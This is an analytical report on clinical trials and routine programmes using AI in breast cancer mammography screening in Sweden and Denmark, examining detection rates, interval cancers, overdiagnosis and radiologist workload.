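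Screening found 338 of the 420 known cancers in the AI group, a sensitivity of 80.5%, and 262 of 355 in the control group, or 73.8%. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.031). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity was higher with AI across age groups and levels of breast density. In women with extremely dense breasts, where tissue that appears white on a mammogram can hide a tumour, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without.

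AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) reports that sensitivity for invasive cancer was 78.3% with AI and 70.9% without. For in situ cancer it was 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without, according to Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, even though radiologists found 68 in situ cancers with AI and only 45 without. The reason is that in situ cancers seldom cause symptoms, so one that screening misses usually stays unknown and is left out of the sensitivity calculation. The control group's 91.8% means 45 found out of 49 known, and the true number of in situ cancers in that group may have been much higher.

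Overall sensitivity has a related weakness, since harmless cancers found at screening raise it too. The AI group had 65 more known cancers than the control group. If all 65 were harmless, excluding them would lower the AI group's sensitivity to 273 of 355, or 76.9%. Its lead would shrink from 6.7 percentage points to 3.1, and the remaining lead would come entirely from its 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference that could be due to chance.

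### Sixty-five more cancers

If all 76 additional cancers found at screening would otherwise have appeared before the next round, the AI group should have had about 17 interval cancers, but it had 82. The table breaks down the totals, using figures from Gommers and colleagues and, for screen-detected cancers, from Hernström and colleagues. The AI group comes first in each pair.

| Kind of cancer | Found at screening | Interval cancers | Together |
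|---|---|---|---|
| All | 338 and 262 | 82 and 93 | 420 and 355 |
| In situ | 68 and 45 | 7 and 4 | 75 and 49 |
| Invasive | 270 and 217 | 75 and 89 | 345 and 306 |
| Invasive, larger than 20 mm | 44 and 48 | 38 and 48 | 82 and 96 |
| Invasive, not luminal A | 21 more with AI | 16 fewer with AI | 5 more with AI |

Random assignment should have given the two groups nearly the same number of tumours at the start. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as 420 cancers in the AI group against 355 in the control group only about one time in 45, so some of the difference is probably real. The two main explanations are overdiagnosis and earlier detection. If the cause is earlier detection, the control group has just as many cancers, but some are still undiscovered and will be found at the next screening or later. Each explanation may apply to some of the women.

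A modest improvement in early detection could account for the whole excess. Doctors diagnosed the control group's 355 cancers over one screening interval, which averages about 21 months, so they found about 17 a month. Bringing all diagnoses forward by an average of four months would produce an excess of about 65.

The aggressive cancers fit earlier detection best. Radiologists using AI found 21 more invasive cancers that were not luminal A, and 16 fewer appeared in the following two years. These tumours usually grow fast, so those that screening misses tend to appear soon, and earlier detection should therefore produce a near balance like this one. The AI group also had fewer large invasive cancers in total, 82 against 96. Overdiagnosis cannot explain that reduction, but a difference of 14 could easily be due to chance.

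The slow-growing cancers are harder to interpret. Of the 39 additional invasive cancers in the AI group, only five were of the more aggressive subtypes. The other 34 or so were luminal A or had no recorded subtype. A slow-growing tumour that screening misses may well cause no symptoms for two years, so the control group could have as many that have not yet been found. But slow-growing tumours are also the most likely to be harmless for the rest of a woman's life. Bertolaccini and colleagues point out that most of the additional screen-detected cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and they take this as a sign of real benefit "rather than overdiagnosis". An overdiagnosed invasive cancer would have the same features, so these features cannot be used to tell the two apart.

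The other 26 cancers in the excess were in situ. About half of the additional in situ cancers found at screening were of the highest grade. *The distribution of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) grade in 4232 women*, a Dutch study, treats the three grades of DCIS as separate conditions, each with its own natural course. Low-grade DCIS is the kind most often suspected of being harmless, so it is reassuring that it did not increase. This does not show that all the high-grade cases would have become invasive. Detection of DCIS also rose with AI in the German PRAIM study, so the pattern is probably not peculiar to Malmö.

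If all 65 were overdiagnosed, they would make up 19% of the cancers that radiologists found in the AI group, on top of any overdiagnosis in ordinary screening. Estimates for ordinary screening vary widely. Bertolaccini and colleagues cite a British review panel's range of 11 to 19%. A later British study of 57,000 women estimated that 3.7% of screen-detected cancers were overdiagnosed, as Allegretto reports in *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening*. The near balance among aggressive cancers makes it unlikely that all 65 were overdiagnosed, but the true share can't be estimated from the trial. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that none of the trial's three main analyses had overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer as an outcome.

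### What the next round could show

If the AI group's extra cancers were just found early, that group should have fewer left to find at the next screening, and the control group should catch up. Catching up would not rule out overdiagnosis, because radiologists who overlooked a harmless tumour in 2022 might find it in 2024, especially if they were now using AI. The size and stage of the control group's later cancers would be more informative. If many had grown past 20 mm or reached the lymph nodes, the AI group's earlier diagnoses probably spared some women a more advanced disease. If they were as small as the AI group's cancers had been, the delay would have done little harm.

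Older mammography trials allowed a cleaner test for overdiagnosis because screening stopped. *Overdetection of Breast Cancer* reports 20 years of follow-up after screening ended in two Canadian trials. At the end of screening, the mammography groups had an excess of 33 in situ cancers in one trial and 42 in the other, about a tenth of all cancers. If those cancers were progressive, the control groups should later have developed a matching number of invasive ones, and any remaining excess would suggest overdiagnosis. Women in MASAI are still screened every 18 to 24 months, so that comparison will not be available for many years, if ever.

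Lång told Allegretto in early 2026 that the team also planned to study the number of advanced cancers over the longer term, and was reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible on the earlier mammograms. Wendie Berg and Stamatia Destounis, two American breast radiologists whom Hall interviewed, cautioned that one round of screening cannot show whether the benefits will last.

Cost-effectiveness also depends on how AI changes the number of interval cancers and the total number of cancers. Lång's team was still working on its own cost-effectiveness analysis. In the Swedish model by Lyth and colleagues, AI roughly halves the number of interval cancers and adds none to the total. MASAI's confidence interval allows a reduction in interval cancers of 35% at most, and the AI group had 65 more cancers in total than the control group. The model's estimates of the savings on treatment and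 of the healthy life gained (10.8 years per 1,000 women) are therefore probably too high.

Gommers said that the study "does not support replacing health care professionals with AI", since at least one radiologist still reads every mammogram. Berg welcomed the same result as a good case for "replacing a human double reader". Both descriptions are accurate, because more than nine in ten women in the AI group had one radiologist read their mammograms instead of two. The interval cancer result applies to screening with at least one human reader and offers no direct evidence about clearing mammograms without one.

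## The ScreenTrustCAD study in Stockholm: AI as one of two independent readers

While MASAI was testing AI triage, researchers in Stockholm were testing reader replacement, in which the AI's verdict counts as one of the two readings. Their study, ScreenTrustCAD, ran from April 2021 to June 2022 at Capio S:t Göran, a hospital that screens women in western Stockholm. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reported the results for 55,581 women. Two radiologists and the AI read every woman's mammogram, and no one was randomised.

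### Four ways of reading, one group of women

The hospital already used independent double reading, followed by a consensus discussion between two radiologists if either reader flagged a mammogram. The researchers added Insight MMG, made by the South Korean company Lunit, as a third reader. A flag from any of the three led to a consensus discussion. The radiologists saw the AI's score and its outline of the suspicious area only during that discussion. The two who discussed a case were not always the two who had read it.

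Because each woman had separate verdicts from two radiologists and the AI, the researchers could work out afterwards how any combination of readers would have performed. For example, if only the second radiologist flagged a mammogram and a biopsy then confirmed cancer, that cancer counts as found by the pair of radiologists and by all three readers together, but missed by the AI alone and by the first radiologist plus AI. The researchers always used this last pair to represent replacing one reader with AI.

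This paired design is efficient because every combination of readers is assessed on the same women, so only the cancers on which the combinations disagree affect the result. In a randomised trial, one group may contain more cancers than the other by chance, which makes the comparison less precise.

The researchers set the AI's threshold for flagging an examination by running the software on 6,625 older examinations from Capio S:t Göran and another Stockholm hospital. They chose the score at which one radiologist plus AI would have found 2% more cancers than two radiologists, and kept it fixed throughout the study.

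ScreenTrustCAD excluded 2,763 women with breast implants because the software had not been validated for them. It also did not include women with a previous breast cancer or a very high hereditary risk, since they did not attend ordinary screening.

### Cancers found and women recalled

| | Two radiologists | One radiologist plus AI | AI alone | Two radiologists plus AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for discussion | 4,104 | 4,972 | 3,162 | 6,002 |
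| Recalled | 1,629 | 1,556 | 861 | 1,716 |
| Recalled, no cancer found | 1,379 | 1,295 | 615 | 1,447 |
| Cancers found | 250 | 261 | 246 | 269 |
| Invasive cancers | 195 | 200 | 187 | 206 |
| Cancers found, relative to two radiologists | 1 | 1.04 | 0.98 | 1.08 |
| Confidence interval | | 1.00 to 1.09 | 0.93 to 1.04 | 1.04 to 1.11 |

The researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 15%, so a combination would fail if its confidence interval extended below 0.85. They took the figure from an earlier Swedish study, in which the least sensitive quarter of radiologists had 15% lower sensitivity than the most sensitive quarter. The margin was generous, equal to 37 of the 250 cancers, but its size made little difference to the result because even the AI alone was unlikely to be more than 7% worse.

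One radiologist plus AI also did better than two radiologists by the researchers' test (p = 0.017), but the evidence is thin because it rests on 27 cancers. Only the AI flagged 19 of them, and only the second radiologist flagged the other eight. If the AI and the second radiologist were equally good at finding cancers the first radiologist missed, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in 20. Of the net gain of 11 cancers, five were invasive and six were in situ, so the question of overdiagnosis arises here as it did in MASAI, though the numbers are much smaller.

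Subtracting one column of the table from another shows what the hospital would give up by replacing the second radiologist, and what it would get in return:

| Flagged by nobody else | Mammograms | Women recalled | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second radiologist | 1,030 | 160 | 8 |
| AI | 1,898 | 87 | 19 |

The AI raised nearly twice as many lone flags (examinations flagged by no other reader) as the second radiologist, but these led to about half as many recalls and more than twice as many detected cancers. Replacing the second radiologist with the AI meant 868 more consensus discussions, an increase of 21%, and 73 fewer recalls, a decrease of 4%. Recalls fell because the radiologists at the consensus discussion dismissed the great majority of the AI's lone flags.

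The AI-only column calls for more caution than the others, even though it shows 47% fewer recalls and nearly as many cancers. The radiologists who discussed the AI's flags also knew whether their colleagues had flagged the same images, which they wouldn't know in a programme where only the AI read. Nobody knows how well they would then separate the 246 cancers from the other 2,916 flagged mammograms. Dembrower and colleagues add that an AI-only programme would first have to take account of previous mammograms and current symptoms, and that no doctor would look at most of the images.

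The 4% gain is far smaller than MASAI's 29%, perhaps partly because of the paired design. The radiologists read without seeing any AI output, so the software could increase detection only by flagging cancers they had missed. It could not improve their own reading, and the MASAI researchers offered such an improvement as one explanation for their result.

### From reading to discussion

Double reading for 100,000 women takes 200,000 readings, and replacing one radiologist with AI removes half of them. Consensus discussions rise by 1,562, from 7,384 to 8,946. Dembrower and colleagues argue that the time saved would be considerable even if a discussion took five times as long as a reading.

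If their assumption is extended to count both radiologists in each discussion, the 7,384 discussions under double reading take as much time as 73,840 readings, which brings the total to the equivalent of about 274,000 readings. With AI as one reader, the total is about 189,000. The work therefore falls by 31% rather than 50%, and discussion grows from about a quarter of it to nearly half. Fewer recalls would also save about 131 hours per 100,000 women if an assessment takes an hour, as it does in Norway.

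The discussions would also change, because at least 1,898 of the 4,972 flagged mammograms (38%) would be flagged only by the AI. The radiologists would spend much of their time deciding whether spots that no colleague had found suspicious were real abnormalities.

### How radiologists treated the AI's flags

A second paper from the study examines how well they did this. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (2025), Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues sorted the flagged mammograms by which reader had flagged them. The analysis covered 54,991 women, slightly fewer than in the first report, and 235 cancers.

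| Flagged by | Mammograms | Women recalled | Cancers | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% |
| One radiologist and AI | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2% |

When only one reader flagged a mammogram, the woman was three times as likely to be recalled if that reader was a radiologist rather than the AI. But recalled women were more than six times as likely to have cancer if the reader was the AI. The pattern was the same when two readers flagged a mammogram. When both radiologists flagged it but the AI did not, 360 women were recalled, and nine of them had cancer.

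The table also shows why the AI works well alongside a radiologist. The AI flagged 61 of the 70 cancers that only one of the two radiologists flagged. It flagged 217 of all 235 cancers, while a radiologist reading alone flagged 181 on average. Some of this lead comes from the AI flagging more mammograms overall (5.5%, against about 4.3% for the average radiologist).

Dembrower and her co-workers had been concerned that radiologists might agree with the AI too readily when it was wrong, or not readily enough when it was right. The radiologists dismissed 1,800 of the 1,886 mammograms that only the AI had flagged, and more than a fifth of the women they did recall had cancer. This suggests that they did not trust the AI too much, which would have led to many recalls with few cancers among them. They also gave little weight to the absence of an AI flag, since they recalled most women whom both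 colleagues had flagged and the AI had not.

The high yield among the 86 women recalled on the AI's flags does not directly show whether the radiologists should have recalled more of the 1,800 who went home. They would have recalled about 268 women at the rate they applied to a lone radiologist's flags. Perhaps they recognised the real tumours and correctly dismissed almost everything else, which would also produce a high yield. Or perhaps they dismissed early cancers that they could not see for themselves. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes the researchers' acknowledgement that the low recall rate might reflect "image signs that are less obvious for a radiologist" and not mistrust. The title of an accompanying editorial by the American radiologist Lars Grimm, *Radiologists Were Wrong to Mistrust the Machines*, is therefore more definite than the data allow,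 though Grimm did say that longer follow-up would give a fuller picture.

The comparison is also slightly biased against the AI. When only the AI had flagged a mammogram, those at the discussion knew that two radiologists had seen nothing, whereas only one had disagreed when a single radiologist flagged it. Dembrower and colleagues think this made the discussion more likely to dismiss the AI's flags, so the study probably understates what AI can contribute. In a programme that has replaced one reader with AI, only one radiologist can disagree with the AI.

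The consensus discussion worked very well against false alarms, perhaps too well. But it cannot catch a cancer when the AI and the remaining radiologist both clear the mammogram, because no discussion then takes place. The eight cancers that only the second radiologist flagged would have been missed this way. The study also cannot show how much seeing the AI's result sways a radiologist who is still reading, because its radiologists read unaided. Researchers have had to examine that in reading experiments.

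### Limits of the study

The study counted only cancers confirmed within three months of the mammogram. Even with longer follow-up, interval cancers, which were MASAI's main outcome, cannot settle whether one radiologist plus AI does as well as two radiologists. Two radiologists and the AI read every mammogram, and a flag from any of them could lead to recall, so no group of women was screened by only one radiologist plus AI. The planned 23-month follow-up can still show how many of the dismissed AI flags were early cancers.

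The paired design also assumes, as the Dutch and Norwegian calculations did, that a radiologist reads the same way with or without a colleague.

The study took place at one hospital, with one make of X-ray machine and one AI product. The 11 radiologists had a median of 17 years' experience, and one of them, Karin Dembrower, led the study at the hospital. The researchers picked Lunit's software because it performed best of three in their own earlier comparison, and they set its threshold partly on the hospital's own images. Another programme could not assume the same performance. Conditions differ even within Stockholm. At Karolinska University Hospital, the second reader can see the first reader's decision and the machines come from another manufacturer, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*.

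Lunit reimbursed the hospital's costs for the study, and Fredrik Strand, the senior researcher, had received speaker fees from the company. Public bodies and the Swedish Cancer Society also funded the work. Dembrower and colleagues state that no funder had a role in the design, analysis or writing.

### AI in routine use since 2023

The hospital began using the software routinely in June 2023, before interval cancer results were available. Lunit (2023) announced a three-year licence agreement the same month. One radiologist and the AI now read each mammogram, and the consensus discussion works as it did in the study. According to Capio S:t Göran (2023), the AI does not make diagnoses or decisions, and the change was expected to free one radiologist from screening work. Strand told Karolinska Institutet (2023) that hospitals must choose a system tested on images from their own type of equipment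 and must keep monitoring it.

In December 2024, Dembrower presented a comparison of nine months with AI (July 2023 to March 2024) and nine months before it (July 2018 to March 2019). Imaging Technology News (2024), relaying Lunit's announcement, reports that recalls fell from 2.8% to 2.5%, detection rose from 4.8 to 5.5 cancers per 1,000 women, and reading time fell by 36%. The last figure is close to the 31% calculated above.

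The rise in detection is doubtful. AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* (2024) reports 93 cancers in 16,217 women before and 154 in 26,629 after, or 5.7 and 5.8 per 1,000, which are practically the same. Other figures for the earlier period are also inconsistent. Imaging Technology News reports that 16.9% of recalled women had cancer before AI, but also that 89.6% of recalls were false positives, and the two should add up to 100%. Even if the numbers were consistent, the periods are five years apart with a pandemic between them, so a difference could have many causes. Nicholls's *One AI, one radiologist* reports newer figures that Dembrower presented at a conference in September 2025, also from a before-and-after comparison, in which recalls fell by 26% and detection rose by 12.2%.

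The gain in working conditions is easier to believe. Radiologists no longer read mammograms in the evenings and at weekends, and the wait for a clinical mammogram, one done outside routine screening, fell from five or six weeks to nothing. Screening still runs late, and faster reading does not help much if there are too few appointments. Capio S:t Göran's quality report for 2025 gives the interval between invitations as 25.5 months against a target of 24, and lists shorter screening queues among the hospital's aims for 2026.

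Dembrower said in December 2024 that interval cancer results would be available by June 2025, but the researchers do not appear to have published any by December 2026. Nicholls writes that the hospital has meanwhile been shifting its attention to reading by AI alone.

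## The Capital Region of Denmark: AI triage in routine screening

The Capital Region of Denmark, which includes Copenhagen, began using AI in routine breast screening on 18 November 2021, a year and a half before the Stockholm hospital did. It chose AI triage, in which one radiologist reads the mammograms that the software rates as probably normal and two read the rest. The region has to screen about 220,000 women aged 50 to 69 every two years and has too few breast radiologists. Ilse Vejborg, who heads the programme, said in the University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital* that the goal was to reduce the workload without compromising quality.

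### From simulation to routine use

The region first tested a more radical plan on stored images. *An artificial intelligence-based mammography screening protocol* (2022) simulated AI screening on 114,421 of the region's examinations from 2014 and 2015, using the same version of Transpara as MASAI. In the simulation, the software cleared mammograms with scores below 5 and recalled the women with the very highest scores, without a radiologist reading either group. Two radiologists read the mammograms in between. Vejborg (2026), in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening*, gives the sensitivity as 69.7%, against 70.8% for the radiologists' original double reading, and reports a quarter fewer false positives. The researchers also tested the software as the only reader. When they set it to match the radiologists' sensitivity, it produced 5,825 false positives, compared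 with the radiologists' 2,107.

At least one radiologist reads every mammogram, and no woman is recalled on the software's verdict alone. At first, examinations with scores up to 5 had one human reader, and on 3 May 2022 the region raised the limit to 7. The AI formally counts as the first reader for these examinations, so the Danish design combines triage with reader replacement. The human reader is one of 19 senior, full-time breast radiologists. If that radiologist sees something suspicious, this counts as a disagreement with the AI and the case goes to consensus. For higher scores, two radiologists read independently, and the software marks suspicious spots on the images to help them.

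The Danish limit for single reading is more cautious than the Swedish one, since the Capital Region kept two readers for a third of its mammograms, while the Swedish MASAI trial did so for only about 7%.

### The first eleven months

*Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, 2024) compared women screened in the eleven months after the change with women screened in the thirteen and a half months before it. Both groups came from the same screening round, so no woman was in both.

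| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 60,751 | 58,246 |
| Cancers found | 423 | 480 |
| Cancer detection rate per 1,000 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Invasive cancers | 359 | 382 |
| DCIS | 64 | 98 |
| Women recalled | 1,875 (3.09%) | 1,430 (2.46%) |
| False positives | 1,452 (2.39%) | 950 (1.63%) |
| Positive predictive value of recall | 22.6% | 33.6% |

Detection rose by 18% and recalls fell by a fifth, whereas recalls rose slightly in MASAI. About half of the increase in detection was DCIS, which rose from 1.1 to 1.7 per 1,000 women. That is a larger share than in MASAI, where in situ cancers made up 23 of the 76 additional cases, so overdiagnosis is a greater concern here. The increase in invasive cancers was entirely in those of 1 cm or less, which rose from 127 to 164, while larger ones fell from 220 to 201. The share of invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes hardly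 changed (76.7% before and 77.8% with AI).

Workload reportedly fell by 33.5%. Reading all 58,246 mammograms twice would have taken 116,492 readings. The software sent 38,977 mammograms (66.9%) to a single reader, which saved 38,977 readings, or 33.5% of the total. The saving is half the share of mammograms sent to a single reader, so a programme that sent 70% would save 35%. Unlike MASAI's figure of 44.2%, this figure leaves out the work at consensus meetings.

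Fewer recalls could add considerably to the saving. According to Vejborg, the tests for one recalled woman take as long as 30 to 50 readings. At the earlier recall rate, the programme would have recalled about 368 more women in the AI period. Avoiding their assessments would have saved as much time as 11,000 to 18,000 readings take, in addition to the 39,000 readings saved directly. This extra saving is a benefit of AI only if AI caused the fall in recalls.

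### Cancers that the software rated as low risk

Vejborg also reports on a slightly longer period, ending in December 2022, in which the lone readers examined 53,438 mammograms, recalled 215 women and found 14 cancers. That is about one cancer per 3,800 mammograms, close to the rate for low scores in MASAI. If the programme's overall detection rate stayed at 8.2 per 1,000, these 14 were about 2% of all the cancers found. The programme would have missed them at screening if the software had cleared this group without a human reader.

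All 14 were new or had changed since the woman's last mammogram. The radiologists could see this because they had the earlier images, which the software did not use. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Detects More Breast Cancers with Fewer False Positives* (2024) describes one such case. The software gave a 62-year-old woman's mammogram a score of 2 and marked nothing on it. The radiologist noticed a spot that had not been visible in the previous round and recalled her, and tests found an invasive tumour 25 mm across. The earlier images therefore let the lone reader in this design add to the software's work. That advantage may shrink if developers teach their systems to use earlier images, which Lauritzen would like to work on.

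### What else changed between the two periods

Random assignment made the two groups in MASAI alike except for the method of reading. The Capital Region compared screening before and after AI was introduced, so anything else that changed at about the same time can look like an effect of AI. The most important such change was a longer gap between screenings. Invitations were running late, and the median time since a woman's previous mammogram grew from 845 days before AI to 993 days with it, which gave cancers about five more months to grow large enough for a mammogram to show. The gap lengthened by 17.5% and detection rose by 18.4%. Detection does not normally rise in proportion to the gap, because some tumours cause symptoms during the wait and are not counted in the screening figures, but the two increases are close enough that the longer wait could in principle explain much of the rise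 in detection.

Lauritzen and colleagues checked this by comparing women with similar gaps. Their results, from Vejborg's presentation, are shown here as cancers found per 1,000 women, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Time since previous screening | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 to 2.33 years | 7.3 (6.3 to 8.4) | 10.3 (4.5 to 16.1) |
| 2.33 to 2.66 years | 6.4 (5.3 to 7.5) | 9.6 (7.7 to 11.5) |
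| 2.66 to 3.00 years | 6.6 (0.8 to 12.5) | 7.7 (6.8 to 8.7) |

Detection was higher with AI in all three rows, and in the period before AI it did not rise with the length of the gap. Both findings are evidence against the longer wait fully explaining the higher detection with AI. But the difference is statistically significant only in the middle row, and few women in the two periods had gaps of similar length. Judging by the width of the confidence intervals, the longest gap applied to more than 30,000 women in the AI period and only about 700 in the earlier one. The programme also gave priority to women who had already had breast cancer. If it invited them sooner than others, they would raise detection in the first two rows in the AI period.

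The fall in recalls is harder to attribute to AI because the starting point was high. Vejborg gives a recall rate of 2.5% for the previous screening round, from July 2018 to September 2020. The rate then rose to 3.09% and fell to 2.46% after AI was introduced, about the same as in the earlier round. The priority given to women with previous breast cancer might explain the rise, but they made up almost the same share of the groups screened before and after AI (4.6% and 4.7%), so in that case AI did bring recalls down. If the 3.09% was instead a temporary peak, perhaps connected with the pandemic, the rate might have dropped without AI. Within the AI period, the recall rate was 2.72% before the limit for single reading was raised and 2.29% afterwards. This is consistent with fewer second readers leading to fewer false alarms, but also with a general downward trend.

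Part of any improvement may also come from the radiologists' experience rather than the software, because only senior, full-time breast radiologists read alone in the new system. The region introduced the software, the marks on the images and the shorter list for double reading at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. According to EMJ's *AI Enhances Screening Accuracy*, Lauritzen's team planned to measure separately the effects of the triage, the marks and access to earlier mammograms.

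As in MASAI, part of the gain may fade after the first round with a more sensitive method. The start of Danish screening is an extreme example. When the national programme began in 2008, the first round found 9.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and the second found 6.2. Switching from double reading to AI-supported reading is a much smaller change than introducing screening, but nearly all the women in the AI group were having a mammogram read with AI for the first time.

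### Interval cancers after the change

Lauritzen and colleagues followed every woman for at least 180 days, long enough to confirm the cancers found at screening but too short to count those it missed. Amie Lee and Sarah Friedewald, two American breast radiologists, made this point in an editorial on the study. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* quotes their warning that higher detection "may not necessarily translate" into fewer interval cancers, especially because the share of DCIS had risen.

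A larger follow-up by Lauritzen, apparently of the same programme, addresses part of this objection. It compares women screened before and after the change, 270,974 in total, of whom 156,151 had AI-supported screening. With AI, screening found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women, up from 6.5, and the reading workload fell by 36%. Sensitivity rose from 69.7% to 73.3%, and the interval cancer ratio, meaning interval cancers over two years as a share of all known cancers, fell from 30.3% to 26.7%. These last two differences only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

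The last two results are equivalent, since the interval cancer ratio is 100% minus the sensitivity. The ratio also falls whenever screening finds more cancers, even if just as many women are diagnosed between rounds, which seems to be what happened here. If the 6.5 cancers per 1,000 women found without AI were 69.7% of the total, another 2.8 per 1,000 appeared as interval cancers. With AI, 7.8 per 1,000 were 73.3% of the total, which also leaves 2.8. This calculation assumes that all the published figures describe the same women.

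The interval cancer rate stayed at 2.8 per 1,000 even though the programme removed the second reader from about two thirds of mammograms, which is reassuring about safety. It is weaker evidence for the benefit of finding more cancers, because the additional detections did not lead to fewer interval cancers within two years. Some of the additional cancers may be slow-growing tumours that the next round would have found, and some may never have caused harm. Either explanation would fit the higher proportion of slow-growing luminal A tumours in the AI-supported programme. A longer gap between screenings would also add slow-growing tumours, so the larger study still has the main weakness of the first.

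### Southern Denmark: the software on its own

The Region of Southern Denmark, with 1.2 million inhabitants, used its old mammograms to find out where AI would fit best in double reading. Danish health authorities had recommended replacing the first of the two readers with AI if it proved efficient. For *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (2023), Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues ran the same version of Transpara on 257,671 examinations from 2014 to 2018. Two radiologists had read each examination independently, and disagreements had gone to arbitration. The researchers knew which women had developed cancer within two years.

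Transpara has no built-in score above which a mammogram counts as suspicious, so the researchers tried two thresholds. At the first, the software matched the average first reader's sensitivity of 63.7% but would have recalled 4.0% of women instead of 2.7%, which meant 3,369 more recalls. At the second, it matched the first reader's specificity and would have recalled 2.7% of women, but its sensitivity fell to 58.6%. At both thresholds, the software alone did worse than a single radiologist on these measures, and its sensitivity was far below the 73.9% of double reading. In Stockholm, AI alone came close to two radiologists, but it was a different product, and a consensus meeting dismissed most of the 5.7% of mammograms it flagged.

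The software and the first readers also found different cancers. At the first threshold each found 1,301, but the software found 100 fewer of the cancers detected at screening and 100 more of the later interval cancers. It was weakest on some of the more dangerous tumours. Among screen-detected invasive cancers without oestrogen receptors, which do not respond to hormone treatment, the first readers flagged 88 of 94 and the software 60. This comparison favours the human readers, because a cancer counts as screen-detected only if radiologists recalled the woman, but the gap is wider than for other tumours.

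### Replacing the first reader

Elhakim and colleagues next replaced the first reader with the software and kept the second reader's actual decisions. When the software and the second reader disagreed, the researchers used the original arbitration if there had been one. Otherwise, they simulated an arbitrator who was right as often as the real ones had been.

| | Double reading | AI as first reader, sensitivity matched | AI as first reader, specificity matched |
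|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 73.9% | 76.2% | 74.6% |
| Specificity | 97.9% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Recall rate | 2.7% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| Sent to arbitration | 2.9% | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| Screen-detected cancers found | 1,479 | 1,425 | 1,413 |
| Interval cancers flagged | 30 | 130 | 109 |

The software's weakness on tumours without oestrogen receptors practically disappeared when a radiologist read alongside it. Only the higher threshold, in the last column, kept recalls at the same level. The lower threshold would have led to 1,708 more recalls, which Elhakim and colleagues concluded would reduce the time saved on reading.

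The equal or better sensitivity in the table depends on interval cancers that the simulation counted as found. At the higher threshold, AI and one radiologist missed 66 cancers that double reading had found, but were credited with finding 79 more interval cancers. It is uncertain whether a real programme would have found those 79. In an earlier study of interval cancers with at least faint signs on the mammogram, an older version of the software marked the correct spot in only 58% of the cases it flagged. At that rate, the programme would find about 46 of the 79 and detect roughly 20 fewer cancers overall than double reading. The simulation may also overestimate how often an arbitrator would accept the AI's flags, since radiologists at the consensus meetings in Stockholm dismissed 95% of the mammograms that only the AI had flagged.

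Elhakim and colleagues think their method is more likely to underestimate the software. When they also counted cancers found in the next round or up to seven years later, AI's sensitivity was higher than the radiologists' in every comparison. But fast-growing cancers diagnosed years later were probably not yet visible on the earlier mammogram, so a flag on it may have been a coincidence.

### Why it matters which reader the AI replaces

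The second simulation, *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, compared three ways of using AI on 249,402 of the region's mammograms. RSNA's *Easing Workload Pressures While Maintaining Cancer Detection Accuracy* reports that human readings fell by 48.8% when AI replaced the first reader, with no change in detection, and by 48.7% when it replaced the second. Replacing the second reader also cut recalls by 2.2%, or about 150 women, but sensitivity fell by a statistically significant 1.5%.

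In the first study, double reading took about 2.03 human readings per mammogram, including arbitration. With AI as first reader at the higher threshold, this fell by 48.7%, to 1.04. The reduction was slightly less than half because arbitration increased.

Reading order alone does not explain the loss of sensitivity, since the two radiologists in Southern Denmark read without seeing each other's verdicts. But the second reader is usually a senior radiologist, so replacing that reader leaves the AI with the less experienced of the two. In the first study, the arbitrator agreed with the second reader in 61% of disputed cases and with the first reader in 44%, with a slight overlap between the two figures. The difference partly reflects the second readers' skill, but the arbitrator had sometimes been the second reader on the same case. The lesson for a programme replacing one reader is to keep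 its most experienced radiologists as the remaining readers, as the Capital Region had done with its 19 senior radiologists. In the long run, this raises the problem of how younger radiologists will gain experience if the junior reading disappears.

In the third design, AI alone cleared the mammograms with the lowest scores and recalled the women with the highest, and radiologists read only the cases in between. This cut human readings by 49.7% and slightly raised the number of cancers detected, which surprised Elhakim. Part of the gain may come from the simulation itself, because nobody could overrule the software's recalls, and every interval cancer it scored high enough counted as found. Even on these figures, the design seems a poor trade-off, because it saves barely one percentage point more than replacing the first reader, yet removes human judgement from both the clearest negatives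 and the clearest positives.

### Danish practice since the change

Danish programmes cannot use the third design because national guidelines prohibit fully replacing human radiologists. Elhakim considers replacing the first reader more feasible. After the simulations, Southern Denmark began preparing to introduce AI in its own screening and planned to monitor the results. The Capital Region has continued with triage and, by February 2026, had moved from version 1.7.0 of Transpara to version 2.1.0, so the first-year comparisons are based on software it no longer uses.

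National quality figures provide little evidence about AI so far. RKKP's *Dansk Kvalitetsdatabase for Mammografiscreening Årsrapport 2024* (2024), the annual report of the Danish screening database, found that all five regions met the standards for recalls and interval cancers in the seventh screening round. In the Capital Region, that round ran from October 2020 to April 2023, so its results combine data from women screened with and without AI. Vejborg runs the programme, chairs the database's steering group and co-authored the before-and-after study. Another co-author, Nico Karssemeijer, was a founder of the company that makes the software.

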